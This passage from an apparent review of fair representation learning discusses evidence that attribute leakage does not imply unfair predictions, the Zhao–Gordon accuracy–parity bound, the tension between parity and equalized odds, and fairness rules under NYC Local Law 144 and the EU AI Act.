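In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether hiding an attribute better is associated with fairer classification. One dataset was the skewed collection of tweets from Han's earlier experiments, labeled by sentiment and dialect. The other contained online biographies, each labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. For each dataset, they froze a language model and trained further layers using eight methods, running each method five times.

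Shen's group then trained a new neural network to recover the attribute from the last hidden layer. To measure fairness, they calculated the difference between the two groups' true positive rates for each label, then took the root mean square of those differences. The table gives recovery in percent and these gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Recovery, tweets | Gap, tweets | Recovery, biographies | Gap, biographies |
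|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| INLP (linear erasure) | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Gate (adds the attribute to the input) | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| FairBatch (resampling) | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| EO-GLB (reweighted losses) | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
| Contrastive, mixing everyone | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
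| Contrastive, mixing within each label | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

The Gate model is the clearest evidence that leakage does not necessarily make decisions unfair. It gives the classifier the sensitive attribute, so recovery is perfect, yet its decisions are among the fairest on both datasets. It also uses balanced training, which discourages the classifier from treating dialect as a clue to sentiment. Knowing the dialect may then help the classifier interpret the same words correctly in both groups.

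Shen's group also calculated the correlation between how well a method hid the attribute and how fair its decisions were. A positive correlation would mean that better hiding goes with fairer decisions. The correlation was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies, and the group concluded that a fair representation doesn't imply fair predictions.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the Gate result. To calculate them, Shen's group fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples from each of five families of methods. However many samples they drew, they had only eight methods to compare. On the biographies, the correlation across the eight averages in the table is about −0.6, but it changes to about +0.3 when the two contrastive methods are left out.

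Only one method on one dataset brought recovery near chance, so the experiment mostly covers representations that leak heavily. It also measured differences in true positive rates, whereas Δ limits the demographic parity gap. The results don't contradict the theorem that completely hiding the group guarantees demographic parity.

No one seems to have directly replicated Shen's result. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites it alongside a similar result of its own, but that paper tested a different property, how strongly models associate words such as "woman" with particular jobs.

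### Mixed evidence from chest X-rays

The closest later tests use medical images, and one of them did find a link between recoverable attributes and unequal errors. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained diagnostic models with many different settings and measured how well a new classifier could recover each patient's age, race or sex. Models from which the attribute was easier to recover also had larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 across five combinations of diagnosis and attribute. Yang's group caution that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The correlations also don't show that removing the attribute would close the gaps, because the training settings could affect both the gaps and how easily the attribute is recovered.

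Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether diagnoses depend on a recoverable attribute. They removed linearly recoverable information about one attribute at a time from frozen representations and retrained linear classifiers to diagnose ten findings. Sex was easy to recover, with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.77, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018. The diagnoses thus depended much more on heart failure than on sex. A nonlinear network could still recover sex after the linear removal, so the experiment doesn't show what complete removal would do.

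In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari reported that linear erasure can nevertheless make decisions fairer. They used LEACE to erase age, race and sex together from the representations of two X-ray models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and measured how often diagnostic networks classified sick patients as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, this rate was 16.7 points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after. With RAD-DINO, the difference fell from 13.6 points to 10.1. The AUROC for nonlinear recovery of age also fell further in BiomedCLIP, from 0.82 to 0.56, than in RAD-DINO, where it fell from 0.85 to 0.69.

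The results for sex resembled those in the car lender's data. Both before and after erasure, a nonlinear network recovered sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly, and the difference in missed diagnoses between men and women was near zero. These results come from three seeds and one dataset. They fit the other X-ray findings if unfairness depends on how a classifier uses an attribute, which can't be determined from recovery alone.

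### The price of parity

Measuring fairness directly still leaves the question of how small the parity gap should be. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that applies to every classifier. Let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of the two groups with the positive label, Err₀ and Err₁ the classifier's error rates on the groups, and d its demographic parity gap. Then

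$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;|b_0-b_1|-d$$

If a classifier is wrong about 5% of men, the share of men it accepts can differ from the share with the positive label by at most 5 percentage points. The same holds for any group and error rate. So if two groups' acceptance rates differ by d, their shares with the positive label can differ by at most d plus the two groups' error rates.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, a difference of 19.7 points. A classifier with no parity gap must therefore have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 19.7%. It could accept 31% of both groups and be wrong about at least 19.7% of women, or accept 11.3% of both and be wrong about at least 19.7% of men. Allowing a gap of 5 points lowers this minimum to 14.7%. So if a producer certifies a representation with Δ = 0.05, any classifier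 that uses it to predict income will have error rates that add up to at least 14.7%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on these data, varying the weight on an adversary's loss. The last column is the bound calculated from each classifier's parity gap. All figures after the first column are percentages or percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lowest possible sum |
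|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Income is hard to predict, so even the network with no adversary made far more mistakes than the bound requires. This left room to reduce the gap without adding much error. At weight 5, the gap fell by nearly 16 points and overall error rose by less than one. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points more. The bound shows how accurate a fair classifier could be, but a producer needs an experiment like this one to learn how much error fairness adds compared with an ordinary classifier.

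### Parity can conflict with equal error rates

The absence of leakage alone guarantees only demographic parity, although Elazar and Goldberg argued in 2018 that in their setup a representation with no leakage also satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity. Suppose an encoder sends every high earner in the Adult data to z = 1, along with enough low-earning women to make the rates equal for men and women. Then 31% of each group has z = 1, and z contains no information about sex. A lender who accepts everyone with z = 1 makes no mistakes about men but accepts 22% of low-earning women, which violates equalized odds by 22 points.

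Parikh and colleagues measured this conflict in 2026. They widened the difference between groups by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, then trained fair normalizing flows at or near their strongest setting. One version hid group membership across all people, and the other hid it only among people with the same label. The table shows three of their seven tasks, with gaps in percentage points.

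| Task | What the encoder hides | AUROC for the task | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nothing | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Adult | The group | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Adult | The group within each label | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch census | Nothing | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch census | The group | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Dutch census | The group within each label | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |
| Edema on X-rays | Nothing | 0.84 | 15 | 10 |
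| Edema on X-rays | The group | 0.83 | 1 | 5 |
| Edema on X-rays | The group within each label | 0.83 | 5 | 2 |

Hiding group membership across all examples brought the parity gap close to zero in every case. It made equalized odds worse on four of the five tabular datasets but better on the fifth and on both X-ray tasks. Hiding group membership only among examples with the same label usually preserved more accuracy and made error rates more equal.

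A certificate near zero is therefore a sensible aim only when demographic parity is the right goal. Parity may be the right goal if the labels record past discrimination, since accurate predictions would repeat it. It makes little sense in breast cancer screening, where a model would have to flag men and women at the same rate even though very few men get the disease. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) also doubt that fair representations suit tasks in which accuracy matters most. They prove limits on what the methods can achieve when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

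### What current rules measure

Researchers often cite the law to explain why fairness needs checking. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) mentioned regulators who would have to certify that a representation is fair to use. Luo and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144 and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule as legal uses of group fairness. Neither rule requires a bound on every possible classifier.

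New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum for these ratios.

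The 80% rule is an investigators' rule of thumb from federal guidelines issued in 1978, which generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects.

Both rules use ratios, which a certificate for the parity gap doesn't directly limit. With a certificate of 5 points, an employer who selects 50% of men would select at least 45% of women, a ratio of at least 90%. An employer who selects 10% of men could select only 5% of women, a ratio of 50%. To guarantee a ratio of 80% in that case, the certificate would have to be 2 points or lower. Several of FARE's certificates for new medical tasks were 12 points, which would guarantee a ratio of 80% only if the group selected more often were selected at least 60% of the time.

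Article 10 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap. The act now applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for these systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but left the data-governance requirements themselves unchanged.

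In late 2026, an employer in New York must measure a particular tool's decisions, while a European provider has another year before it must comply with Article 10. A producer's certificate could support either assessment, but the New York employer would need the audit even if the certificate were zero.
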